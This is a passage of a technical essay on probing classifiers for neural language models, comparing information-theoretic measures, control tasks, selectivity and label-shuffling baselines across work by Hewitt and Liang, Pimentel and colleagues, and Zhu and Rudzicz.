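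Garg found another problem when comparing datasets. A probe's gain over its baseline can fall because the data are less informative, even if the representation is no worse. He trained transformers on simulated meta-analyses, in which the model has to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. Probes then predicted the total precision of the studies, with their reported sampling variances as the baseline. On data with noisier studies, the gain from adding the hidden states fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (as a share of the target's variance), but the most that any predictor of the same kind could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. A normalised version of the gain stayed at 0.95, so the model was still using nearly all the available information.

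Garg's baselines for published work don't use the network. He trained classifiers on short sequences of words or characters from conversations to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and they were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The published probes on Llama-2-Chat's activations scored 94 to 98 per cent. The role-played conversations in that dataset were written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

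### Why processing can help

Pimentel and Cotterell define a quantity that doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. They imagine an agent who starts with a prior, observes N labelled examples d_N and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N),

where each H_θ is the agent's average loss under the true distribution. The agent predicts the label from its general frequency in the first term and from the vector in the second.

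Processing can make information about a label easier to extract. Suppose a language has 1,000 equally common, unambiguous words, half nouns and half verbs. One-hot vectors contain the full 1 bit about the label. An agent who has seen 100 of the words knows their labels but has to guess the rest, so it extracts only about 0.1 bits. Suppose a network then replaces each vector with a single number, 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. This discards the word's identity and adds no information about its label. Yet after the same 100 examples, the agent extracts almost the full bit, because it has learned what the two numbers mean.

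The value can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell give the example of two unrelated variables and an agent that expects them to match. With two classes and no data yet, the agent gives the matching class a probability of 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2. Its loss is 1.085 bits with the second variable and 1 bit without it, so the information is −0.085 bits.

As N grows, the value approaches the ordinary mutual information if the agent's family of distributions includes the true one, and the usable information for that family if it doesn't. The online codelength grows without limit because each new label adds to it. Pimentel and Cotterell show that the surplus description length also diverges when one measures the surplus over the true entropy. If one instead sets a tolerance above that entropy, as Whitney and colleagues recommend in practice, the surplus description length stops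 growing once the probe reaches the target.

The experiments only approximate this ideal agent. Pimentel and Cotterell trained an ordinary probe with weight decay, which gives the single most probable set of weights rather than an average over all plausible ones. They repeated this for 50 dataset sizes, from one example to a whole treebank, and plotted the information against dataset size. The definition already includes one baseline, an agent that knows only the label frequencies. But given enough data, any vectors that tell words apart will beat that baseline, so Pimentel and Cotterell also plotted a curve for random vectors, with one fixed vector per word type. The gap between a trained network's curve and the random one at a given number of examples then measures how much easier the network makes the task.

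## Did the probe learn the task, or does the representation encode it?

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". They use control tasks to tell the two apart. Pimentel and colleagues reject the question as a "false dichotomy". They argue that if the purpose of probing is to estimate I(T;R), a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate. Zhu and Rudzicz defend the dichotomy in the same paper that argues that control tasks and control functions are equivalent.

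Part of the disagreement is about the word "or". Pimentel and colleagues assume in a footnote that it is exclusive, so only one of the two explanations can be true. Zhu and Rudzicz defend a "non-exclusive-or" version, in which both can be true. This version doesn't settle whether a probe can achieve a low loss without much help from the representation.

### Two causes of a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz answer with the identity they use throughout:

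cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

A low loss can come from a high I(T;R) or from a low KL term, and they describe a low KL term as the probe learning the task. They write that these two scenarios correspond exactly to Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy.

The identity supports them less well when H(T) − I(T;R) is written as H(T|R). The loss is then the sum of H(T|R) and the KL term. Neither can be negative, so the loss is close to zero only if both are. If the vectors carried no information about the label, even a probe that reduced the KL term to zero would have a loss of H(T).

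If a probe's expected loss is low, R must therefore contain at least H(T) minus that loss in information about T. For BERT on English parts of speech, this lower bound was 3.38 bits. The bound holds even if the probe has a thousand hidden units or memorised its training data, so Hewitt and Liang's question can't undermine the claim that BERT's vectors contain this much information.

A probe's loss can show that a representation contains information, but not that the information is missing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used linear probes to predict the answer to multiple-choice questions, A to D, from the hidden vectors of five variants of a vision-language model. For three variants, the probe's loss was higher than the entropy of the answers, so the lower bound on the information was zero. Yet for all five, the probe was over 25 percentage points more accurate on real answers than on random ones.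 A probe can choose the right letter often and still have a high loss if it is very confident when it is wrong.

The guarantee also covers information of any kind, including word identity. The earlier example compared two representations of 1,000 unambiguous words: a one-hot vector for each word, and a single number that was 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. Once a probe has learned every word's label, I(T;R) is 1 bit and both the KL term and the loss are 0 for either representation. But the probe had to memorise a list to label the one-hot vectors, while the single number already separated nouns from verbs.

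This is the difference Hewitt and Liang were asking about, but every term of the identity is the same in both cases. A low KL term in Zhu and Rudzicz's sense is therefore not equivalent to a probe that has "just learned the task" in Hewitt and Liang's. Zhu and Rudzicz say that a good probe should minimise the KL term, while Hewitt and Liang are concerned with how much the probe has to learn from its own labels to do so.

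### Comparing representations

The two causes do become rival explanations when a researcher compares two losses. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit and a researcher probes two representations, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty, H(T\|R) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| KL term | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Guaranteed information | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| True information | 0.70 | 0.60 |

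A contains more information, but B has the lower loss only because its probe fits better. Both lower bounds are correct, but they don't show which representation contains more information, because the true value for A may be much higher than its bound. The negative gains in Turkish and other languages were a real example. BERT's vectors had a higher loss than static vectors, even though the static vectors can't contain more information than BERT's.

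More data can make a ranking more stable. Zhu and colleagues suggest running a pilot study, setting a margin of half the difference between the two scores, and then collecting enough data to guarantee that each score is within that margin of the best possible for that kind of probe. If the pilot scores are ten percentage points apart, the margin is five points. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 40,000 training examples to meet that margin.

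This figure is too low for a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues count the possible probes by multiplying the number of weights by the number of values a weight can take. They should have raised the number of values to the power of the number of weights, in which case the same bound requires about 73 million examples. The method still seems useful as a rule of thumb, because in their experiments the recommended datasets always gave more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

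If the best linear probe differs from the true distribution, part of the KL term would remain even with unlimited data. The ranking would then be reliable for the information that linear probes can use, but not necessarily for I(T;R).

### What "encode" is supposed to mean

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the right probe depends on what a researcher wants to know. They borrow an example from neuroscience, sometimes called the problem of "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but this wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects.

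A researcher who only wants to know whether a property can be predicted from a representation can use an unrestricted probe. A researcher who wants to know whether later parts of the network could use the property should choose a probe that resembles those parts. Many choose linear probes for this, although most computations between layers are nonlinear. A third aim is to learn whether the network has organised the property in a simple way. The form of the probe is then the hypothesis about how the property is organised, and success is more interesting with a simpler probe.

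Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe suits a study of whether a property can be predicted from a representation, while Hewitt and Liang's preference for selective probes suits a study of how a network organises the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states the narrower claim that a probing experiment can test. The representation must have features that predict the property, and a specific family of functions must be able to use those features after training on a specific dataset. The predictions must also hold for new examples and be better than those from a baseline representation. A lower bound on I(T;R) supports only the part of this claim about prediction.

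Hewitt and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary integer assigned to each sentence would contain as much information about the sentence's properties as BERT's representation does.

None of this shows whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the networks' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' representations. A probe can therefore succeed because the representation contains the information, even if the network doesn't use it to make decisions.

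### The lookup table

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Every token of a word has the same label, so context has no ambiguity to resolve. They argue that this rule, together with the random choice of labels, may make the task relatively trivial and unlike natural language.

To illustrate this, they describe a "probe" with no learned parameters that reaches the ceiling on control accuracy, a little over 97 per cent for the Penn Treebank. It looks up each word in the training data and returns the label it finds there, or the most common label overall if the word is unknown.

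The table has no learned parameters, but it is not small, since it needs an entry for every word type in the training data. It also receives the word itself as input, whereas a probe on ELMo receives a vector that changes with the sentence, so it has to identify the word from that vector before it can return the label. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how well a probe can do this, so it helps that their task has no linguistic content.

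Lookup also works fairly well on real labels. In *Pareto Probing*, a similar dictionary gave the correct part of speech for 72 to 87 per cent of words in five languages, and the correct dependency label for 58 to 68 per cent. These results support Hewitt and Liang's concern that memorising words can account for much of a probe's score.

The control task's lack of ambiguity is a more serious limitation, and it makes the control too lenient. On the real task, a probe could also memorise combinations of words, such as that "love" is a verb after "they". This never helps on the control task, where each word always has the same label, so control accuracy may underestimate how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

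### Whose memorisation?

Pimentel and colleagues ask, "But why should we punish memorization?" Knowing a language involves general rules, but people also have to memorise its words. They argue that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. This is close to what happened in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments. Their probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, so the most selective was in practice the one that memorised random labels worst.

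Hewitt and Liang could reply that their stated aim is to learn about the representation, so it matters whether the network or the probe did the memorising. If ELMo learned from its training text that "cat" behaves like a noun, a probe should be able to detect this fact about ELMo. But the result is little evidence about ELMo if the probe learned it from labelled sentences in the treebank. Selectivity is meant to penalise only the probe's memorisation.

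The reply doesn't always work. ELMo might encode the parts of speech of different words so irregularly that only a probe with a large memory can decode them. A selective probe would miss this information. A larger probe might find it, but its score alone wouldn't show whether it had decoded the information from ELMo or learned the words' parts of speech from its training labels.

*Pareto Probing*, which has the same lead author as the critique, is closer to Hewitt and Liang's position because it treats a probe's ability to memorise as a form of complexity to be weighed against accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues measured this ability by giving random labels to individual tokens instead of word types and calculating the probe's accuracy on the training set.

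### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2, an early language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. For this method, they trained a short sequence of vectors, called a prefix, and put it in front of the sentence so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech. They also tried all three methods on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

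| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Random labels | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model. But on the random model it barely beat always choosing the most common tag (12.6 per cent), which suggests that it learns the least on its own. All three methods also learned random labels much better from the trained model than from the random one. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. They trained for only one pass through the data, so the gap between the two models might shrink with more training.

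Hewitt and Liang's probes, by contrast, learned random labels better from an untrained LSTM than from ELMo's second layer. But that LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. In both cases, control accuracy was probably higher when the representation made words easier to recognise.

Selectivity can be high because words are harder to recognise from the vectors, as may be the case with ELMo's second layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive.

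*Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of networks trained on small formal tasks, addresses both sides' concerns. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than a simple baseline, so the probe's ability to learn does not by itself explain the high scores on real labels. The study also repeated an analysis using a probe with a hidden layer, in case the linear probe had missed something. In one transformer, accuracy rose only from 96.1 to 96.9 per cent.

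### Proper names ending in -s

The two sides also disagree about why the larger probe so often tagged singular names such as "Dataproducts" as plural. If the probe wrongly combined separate features, as Hewitt and Liang suspect, this would be an example of a less selective probe representing the network less faithfully.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They believe that a researcher who relies on a selective probe will misinterpret the representation more often, because more complex probes are more accurate overall. They recommend using the best-performing probe.

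The overall difference is only one word in a thousand, so it gives little support for a general rule. It also combines gains on some kinds of words with losses on others, and the total score doesn't show which of these differences come from ELMo.

Pimentel and colleagues apply the same argument to ELMo's second layer, which did no better than an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors when Hewitt and Liang used a probe with a hidden layer. (Pimentel and colleagues mistakenly describe this baseline as the word vectors themselves.) Here too they recommend a more complex probe. But the second layer did slightly better than the baseline with a linear probe, and the larger probe removed the difference. By their theorem, a perfect probe would show no difference if ELMo and the baseline both give every token a unique vector. They accept that the linear result may show that the information is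 more accessible in ELMo, which is much of what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know.

The quality of the labels is one kind of evidence that could settle the disagreement about names. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, puts the accuracy of taggers at the time at about 97.3 per cent and sees limited room for improvement from better machine learning or better features. The probes had reached the same level, so some of their remaining errors may be due to the labels. The linguist Meurers and a co-author developed a way to find such problems by searching a corpus for identical word sequences with different tags, and tried it on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. If the same company name is tagged singular in one place and plural in another, what looks like a probe's mistake may be an annotator's error. Inconsistent labels alone would not explain why the linear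 probe made fewer of these mistakes, but a larger probe might be more likely to learn the inconsistencies.

ELMo's own predictions would be more direct evidence. ELMo is a language model, so a researcher could check whether it gives the higher probability to "is" or "are" after "Dataproducts". If "is" is more probable, ELMo treats the name as singular, and the larger probe's plural tag misrepresents ELMo. If "are" is more probable, the plural tag is wrong by the treebank's labels but may describe ELMo correctly.

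A researcher could also count these mistakes for probes of many sizes. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, the mistakes should become rarer as the loss on new sentences falls. If Hewitt and Liang are right, they should become more common as selectivity falls, even between probes with the same loss. The probe with ten hidden units would be a good test, because it is nearly as accurate as the one with 1,000 units but much more selective. Hewitt and Liang examined errors only for probes with the default settings, so their analysis doesn't show whether the smaller probe makes the same mistakes.

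## Are the published controls random enough for the argument?

The equivalence argument assumes that the vectors contain no information about the control labels, I(C;R) = 0, and that the altered vectors contain no information about the real labels, I(T;c(R)) = 0. Zhu and Rudzicz treat both conditions as properties of an ideal control and do not check whether the controls in the two earlier papers meet them. In English, each quantity is roughly three bits or more, so those controls meet neither condition. None of the three papers calculates these values, but they can be calculated from the papers' definitions and the losses that Pimentel and colleagues measured.

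### One label for every word type

Hewitt and Liang define a control label as "a deterministic function of the word type". They draw this function at random, but only once, and from then on the word determines the label. If the vector R reveals the word, it also reveals the control label, and no uncertainty remains:

H(C|R) = 0, and therefore I(C;R) = H(C).

Zhu and Rudzicz need I(C;R) to be zero, which is its lowest possible value, but here it has its highest.

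The control loss then consists of its KL term alone, and subtracting the real-task loss gives

selectivity in bits = KL(labels) − H(T|R) − KL(real).

With perfect probes, both KL terms are zero and the result is −H(T|R), not the I(T;R) expected from the derivation. The two differ by I(T;R) + H(T|R) = H(T), the entropy of the real label. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits and the loss on BERT is 0.23 bits, so I(T;R) is between 3.38 and 3.61 bits. Perfect probes would give a selectivity between −0.23 and 0 bits.

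A trained probe can't quite reach zero loss on the control task, because it has to guess the label of any word missing from its training data. If such words make up 2.9 per cent of the test tokens and the control labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits, these guesses add about 0.10 bits to the control loss. A probe that has memorised every word it has seen, and has a real-task loss of 0.23 bits, would then have a selectivity of −0.13 bits. Selectivity can be clearly positive only if the control probe does badly on words it has seen. This supports Pimentel and colleagues' complaint that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

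Hewitt and Liang's own selectivity, which uses accuracy, also fell below zero in some experiments. The lowest value was for dependency edges on the untrained LSTM, where a probe with one hidden layer got 86.5 per cent of the real edges right and 95.5 per cent of the random ones.

### One assignment or many

In one sense the control labels are independent of the vectors. Before anyone draws the labels, "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to get any particular one, so knowing the word doesn't help to predict its label. But this is only true on average over all the assignments that a researcher might draw. Suppose a language has two equally common words, and a coin toss gives each of them label 1 or label 2:

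| Assignment | "cat" | "dog" | H(C) | H(C\|R) | I(C;R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four pooled | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The derivation describes the pooled row, but a probe trains on a single assignment of labels, and the held-out sentences keep that assignment. Reproducing the pooled row would require drawing new labels between training and testing, which would remove what Hewitt and Liang call the tasks' "strong non-linguistic structure".

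Averaging the results of ten assignments wouldn't help either, because each probe would still train and test on one assignment, in which the word determines the label.

### Do the vectors reveal the word?

Pimentel and colleagues derive this from their assumption that every contextual vector is unique. The control task also provides evidence of its own. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang's probe with one hidden layer predicted 92.8 per cent of the random labels correctly. Fano's inequality converts an error rate e on K labels into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty:

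H(C|R) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(K − 1).

With e = 0.072 and K = 45, H(C|R) is at most 0.77 bits. If the labels were independent of the vectors, it would equal the full entropy of the labels. That entropy was 3.61 bits even for Pimentel and colleagues' coarser set of 16 tags. The control labels were therefore far from independent of ELMo's vectors, whether or not every vector is unique.

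Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from BERT's hidden vectors back to its input vectors, then looked for the nearest input vector in the same sentence. This identified 93 per cent of tokens correctly from their last-layer vectors. The task was easier than recognising a word among the whole vocabulary, because each example had only 58 tokens on average. The input vectors also include each token's position, which could help tell them apart. Brunner and colleagues argue that position isn't the whole explanation, since earlier work had found that BERT discards much of the position information after the third layer.

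They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the hidden vectors. In the last layer, a token's median contribution to its own vector was only 10.7 per cent. The vectors mix in a lot of context, but a linear map can usually still identify the word.

### Control accuracy on a randomised GPT-2

Li and colleagues questioned the independence assumption for a different reason. Prompting scored as the least selective of their three methods, although it learned the least from a GPT-2 with random weights. They attributed the contradiction to an "implicit assumption" of control tasks, that the representation can't encode random labels, so control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

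If the control labels were independent of the vectors, replacing the network should not change control accuracy, but using random weights lowered prompting's control accuracy from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent. Independence would also limit any method to about 6.58 per cent, the share of the test set with the most common control label. But five of the six control accuracies (three methods on two networks) were above 35 per cent.

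The random network kept the information despite the drop in accuracy. The uniqueness proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers both random and trained weights, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the proof's conditions. So in both versions of GPT-2, a token's vector determines the word and therefore the control label, which means I(C;R) equals H(C). The drop must reflect how well the methods fit the labels. Random weights made the word much harder to learn from the vector, at least in one pass through the training data.

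Prompting may be especially sensitive to the network because the learned prefix acts inside it. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix acts like a set of small added modules, which can steer a trained network but work poorly with the noise of a random one.

Their figures also show a smaller departure from the original design, in that the control labels were evidently spread more evenly than the real tags. The most common real tag covered 12.58 per cent of the test set, nearly twice the share of the most common control label. The constant H(T) − H(C) in the error formula is therefore probably not zero here.

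### Controls that do break the link

Some recent studies use "control task" for a different procedure, in which every example gets its own random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks as random labels that break the relationship between the activations and the property, and doesn't mention word types. Aduah and Meyer kept the original design and mapped each unique word to one random tag. Both calculate selectivity with the same formula, but I(C;R) is near its maximum when each word has a fixed tag and zero when each example gets its own label.

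*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of a three-way classification task across examples. Probes on 13 language models were 69 to 91 per cent accurate with the real labels and averaged 33.2 per cent with the shuffled ones, as expected if the control labels are independent of the vectors. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image-generating diffusion models, permutes the labels within each part of the data. This keeps the label frequencies the same, so H(C) equals H(T) and the constant disappears.

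Shuffling labels does not always make them completely random. *Refit the Probe* moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each label keeps its place in the sequence. If some labels are more common at certain positions and the vectors encode position, the control labels are still slightly predictable. The study therefore compares the control probes' accuracy with that of the best guess for each position. On the task of telling odd counts from even ones, that baseline is 50 per cent, and the average control accuracies were between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent.

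Shuffling also makes one part of the equivalence argument unnecessary, the part about how control tasks and control functions differ. Shuffling the labels while keeping the vectors fixed produces the same kind of random pairs as shuffling the vectors while keeping the labels fixed, so a shuffled dataset can serve as either control.

The two designs are easy to confuse when interpreting a result. *Cosine Misleads* gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the capacity of the probe. But a probe of any size can only guess the random answer to a question it hasn't seen. Above-chance accuracy on held-out questions would more likely come from luck, or from questions that were in both the training and the test data. Capacity can raise held-out accuracy when many tokens share a label, but Li and colleagues' result shows that the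 network also matters in that case.

Zhu and Rudzicz don't make clear which design they used in their own experiment. They write that the control labels and embeddings were "drawn from a uniform random sample once before all experiments". The controls satisfy both assumptions if they drew a label and an embedding for every token, but neither assumption if they drew them for every word type, as in the papers they compare.

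### The English control functions in bits

The second assumption is that the altered vectors contain no information about the real label. Pimentel and colleagues tested three type-level controls. The table gives their English part-of-speech results in bits. H(T) is 3.61 and the loss on BERT is 0.23. The last row shows the value expected if the vectors were independent of the label, since a probe with uninformative input can at best output the overall tag frequencies.

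| Input to the control probe | Control loss | Gain | Information about the tag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText vectors | 0.39 | 0.16 | 3.22 |
| One-hot vectors | 0.64 | 0.41 | 2.97 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.72 | 0.48 | 2.89 |
| Anything independent of the tag | 3.61 | 3.38 | 0 |

The derivation requires the last row. Even fixed random vectors, which sound like the most random control, give a gain only one seventh as large. A probe on these vectors tagged 83 per cent of English words correctly, compared with 95 per cent for a probe on BERT.

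Pimentel and colleagues generated the random vectors once for each word type, so every "cat" in the corpus has the same vector. That vector still identifies the word, so a probe can learn to label it as a noun.

The total information in these vectors depends on how far a word determines its tag. Pimentel and colleagues estimated from tag counts in the treebank that knowing the word leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its tag. If every word has a distinct vector, all three controls contain 3.61 − 0.26 = 3.35 bits, nearly as much as BERT. On this estimate, the KL terms are 0.13 bits for fastText, 0.38 for one-hot vectors and 0.46 for fixed random vectors. The true values are probably somewhat smaller, because such counts tend to underestimate the uncertainty.

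The ranking of the last two controls varies by language. One-hot vectors, which change during training, had a lower loss than fixed random vectors in the seven languages with the most training data and a higher loss in the other four. If both controls contain the same information, this difference must come from how well the probes learned.

Pimentel and colleagues wanted to measure what context adds to the word, so their controls had to preserve the word, and this is not a flaw in their experiment. Zhu and Rudzicz later compared the gain with I(T;R), which would require a control that also removes the word. As an estimate of I(T;R), the measured gain of 0.16 to 0.48 bits is about three bits too low. The KL terms in the error formula are much smaller than this error.

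### Three kinds of random representation

The term "random representation" can refer to three baselines that contain very different amounts of information:

| Baseline | What the researcher draws at random | Information about the label | Lowest possible loss for English tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | A new vector for every token | None | 3.61 bits |
| Random type vectors | One vector for every word type | At most that of the word, I(T;W) | About 0.26 bits |
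| Untrained network | The weights, which then process real sentences | Possibly all that the sentence contains | At most about 0.23 bits, if the vectors are unique |

Only independent noise satisfies Zhu and Rudzicz's assumption. Random type vectors discard context, but an untrained network can preserve it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that transformers with random weights almost surely map different inputs to different representations at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this result concerns the hidden vectors of the whole input taken together. Their own theorem also applies to the last token's vector, which is closer to what a probe on a single word receives. For that vector, the theorem covers only the text up to that token.

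An untrained network can count as a control function in Pimentel and colleagues' sense. If BERT's vector determines the sentence and the token's position, one could in principle recover both from it and run the untrained network on the sentence. The untrained vector is then a function of the BERT vector, as the definition requires. But if the untrained vectors are also unique, they contain the same information, so the true gain is zero and any measured gain comes from the KL terms.

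That doesn't make the untrained network a poor baseline for finding out what training contributes, which is how Zhang and Bowman used it.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to predict molecular properties from a network trained to generate molecules, then repeated this with an untrained network of the same design on the same 32,054 molecules. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. For molecular size and weight, the untrained network did slightly better. The study attributes the decodability of these properties to the architecture and the input features rather than to chemistry learned in training. A comparison with independent noise would not have shown this, because both networks would have scored far above the noise.

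### The difference between the type-level controls

Although neither published control is independent in the required sense, part of Zhu and Rudzicz's result survives. Suppose that R reveals the word, that the control function gives each word a distinct vector, and that both methods use the same real-task probe. The loss with random labels is then KL(labels), and the loss with type vectors is H(T|W) + KL(inputs). Subtracting one from the other gives

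selectivity in bits − measured gain = KL(labels) − KL(inputs) − H(T|W).

The last term depends on the corpus but not on the probe or the network, and is about 0.26 bits for English tags. So the two criteria still differ only by a constant and two KL terms, as in the original derivation. Anyone who only wants to rank probes can ignore the constant, however large it is. In their printed proof, Zhu and Rudzicz state only that I(C;R) is constant, which is also true of type-level labels.

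The KL terms are harder to ignore. With completely random controls, a probe fits well once it outputs the label frequencies, which almost any probe can learn to do. But with type-level labels, KL(labels) is the entire control loss, and it depends heavily on the probe. Voita and Titov's results also suggest this, since their codelengths varied widely between probes for random labels but hardly at all for real tags.

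The two KL terms may still rise and fall together, because both controls require memorisation. A probe has to memorise a label for each word to predict random labels from ELMo's vectors, and each word's usual tag to predict real tags from one-hot or fixed random vectors. A probe that is bad at one task is likely to be bad at the other, so selectivity and gain could favour the same probes, though for a different reason from the one in the derivation. The link should be weaker with fastText, because similar words have similar vectors and the probe can rely less on memory.

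## What complete randomisation leaves for a control to measure

If a researcher randomises completely instead of using type-level controls, both of Zhu and Rudzicz's independence assumptions hold. If the researcher randomises by shuffling, random labels and random inputs are exactly equivalent, and the proof needs no information theory. But complete randomisation also removes most of what a researcher could learn about a probe from a control.

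### Shuffling labels or shuffling vectors

Suppose a dataset has three rows, one per token, with the vectors r₁, r₂ and r₃ and the labels noun, verb and adjective. One researcher leaves the vectors in place and moves the labels up a row, with the top one going to the bottom. Another leaves the labels in place and moves the vectors down a row, with the bottom one going to the top.

| Row | Original pair | Labels moved up | Vectors moved down |
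|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁, noun | r₁, verb | r₃, noun |
| 2 | r₂, verb | r₂, adjective | r₁, verb |
| 3 | r₃, adjective | r₃, noun | r₂, adjective |

The last two columns contain the same three pairs in a different order. If two probes start from the same weights and are trained on these pairs in the same sequence, they end up identical. If the sequence differs, the results may differ slightly, as they do between random seeds.

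The same holds for any number of examples. If a shuffle π gives vector i the label from row π(i), the pairs are (rᵢ, t_π(i)). If we write j for π(i), the pairs become (r_π⁻¹(j), tⱼ), so the labels stay in place and the inverse shuffle moves the vectors. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, use the fact that the set of all permutations is also the set of all their inverses. In probing, this means the two controls also have the same average score over all possible shuffles.

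Statisticians test whether two variables X and Y are independent by shuffling either one and keeping the other fixed. *Association and Independence Test for Random Objects* (2025) describes shuffling Y as the typical approach, while *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shuffles X.

Identical pairs give identical accuracies as well as identical losses, so unlike Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation, the result covers selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang calculate from accuracies. It also has no leftover terms, because matching shuffles have the same label frequencies and the same KL term.

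The identity doesn't cover vectors drawn from a noise distribution, since these may be easier or harder to fit than BERT's. A shuffled vector isn't strictly a control function as Pimentel and colleagues define it, because it depends on the other examples in the dataset as well as on R. It does fit Zhu and Rudzicz's looser description of a control function as a "random processor" on the representation.

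### The condition on training and test data

The shuffles must not move anything between the training set and the test set. Suppose rows 1 and 2 of the table are for training and row 3 is for testing. If the labels are moved, the probe trains on r₁ as a verb and r₂ as an adjective. If the vectors are moved, it trains on r₃ as a noun and r₁ as a verb. Both shuffles produce the same three pairs, but the two probes have different training sets.

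Shuffling each part separately solves this. In one of its controls, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels independently within each cross-validation fold.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and leaves the test labels unchanged. The identity still holds, because shuffling the training vectors the opposite way would produce the same training and test pairs. But single results are likely to vary more, because a shuffle can by accident leave the training labels slightly correlated with the real ones. The probe may then learn a weak version of the real pattern and score above chance on the real test labels. A negative correlation would put it below chance. With balanced labels, these deviations should roughly cancel over many shuffles.

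What a control measures also depends on whether the researcher trains a new probe after each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two permutation tests for split data. The first keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test data, to test whether that particular classifier beats chance. In the second, the researcher trains a new classifier after each shuffle to test whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned from the data. Probing controls normally follow the second procedure.

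### The same constant for every probe

The loss on a completely random control is a fixed entropy, H(C) or H(T), plus a KL term. Suppose the control probe has learned how common each label is and ignores its input, so that the KL term is negligible. Then

selectivity in bits = H(C) − loss on the real task.

H(C) is the same for every probe, so ranking probes by selectivity, highest first, gives the same order as ranking them by loss on the real task, lowest first. In the two-label example of "love", where the control labels have an entropy of 1 bit, real-task losses of 0.479, 0.519 and 0.574 bits give selectivities of 0.521, 0.481 and 0.426 bits.

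If the control probe ignores its input, as Zhu and Rudzicz assume in their appendix, and has learned the label frequencies, subtracting its loss can't change which probe a researcher selects. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas and weakens their recommendation to select probes with a control.

If the control labels have the same frequencies as the real ones, H(C) equals H(T), and the formula becomes Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound on the mutual information, H(T) minus the loss. A researcher can calculate that bound from the label counts and the probe's loss, without training a control probe. The most selective probe is then the one with the lowest loss, which is the probe Pimentel and colleagues recommend.

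*Knowing Before Answering* shows the same pattern for accuracy. All 13 control accuracies were between 32.6 and 34.1 per cent, so subtracting them leaves the language models in the same order, except to break two ties by less than half a percentage point. Those differences are smaller than the variation between shuffles.

A baseline is still useful for judging whether a score is good, and for comparing tasks with different label frequencies. For tasks with two labels, Pries and colleagues study the Dutch Draw baseline, which labels a random subset of the examples 1 and the rest 0. They prove that, with the best subset size, no other classifier that ignores its input has a better expected score on a shuffled test set. This holds for accuracy and any other measure that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For most common measures, researchers can calculate the baseline's score with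 a formula.

### When the control probe overfits

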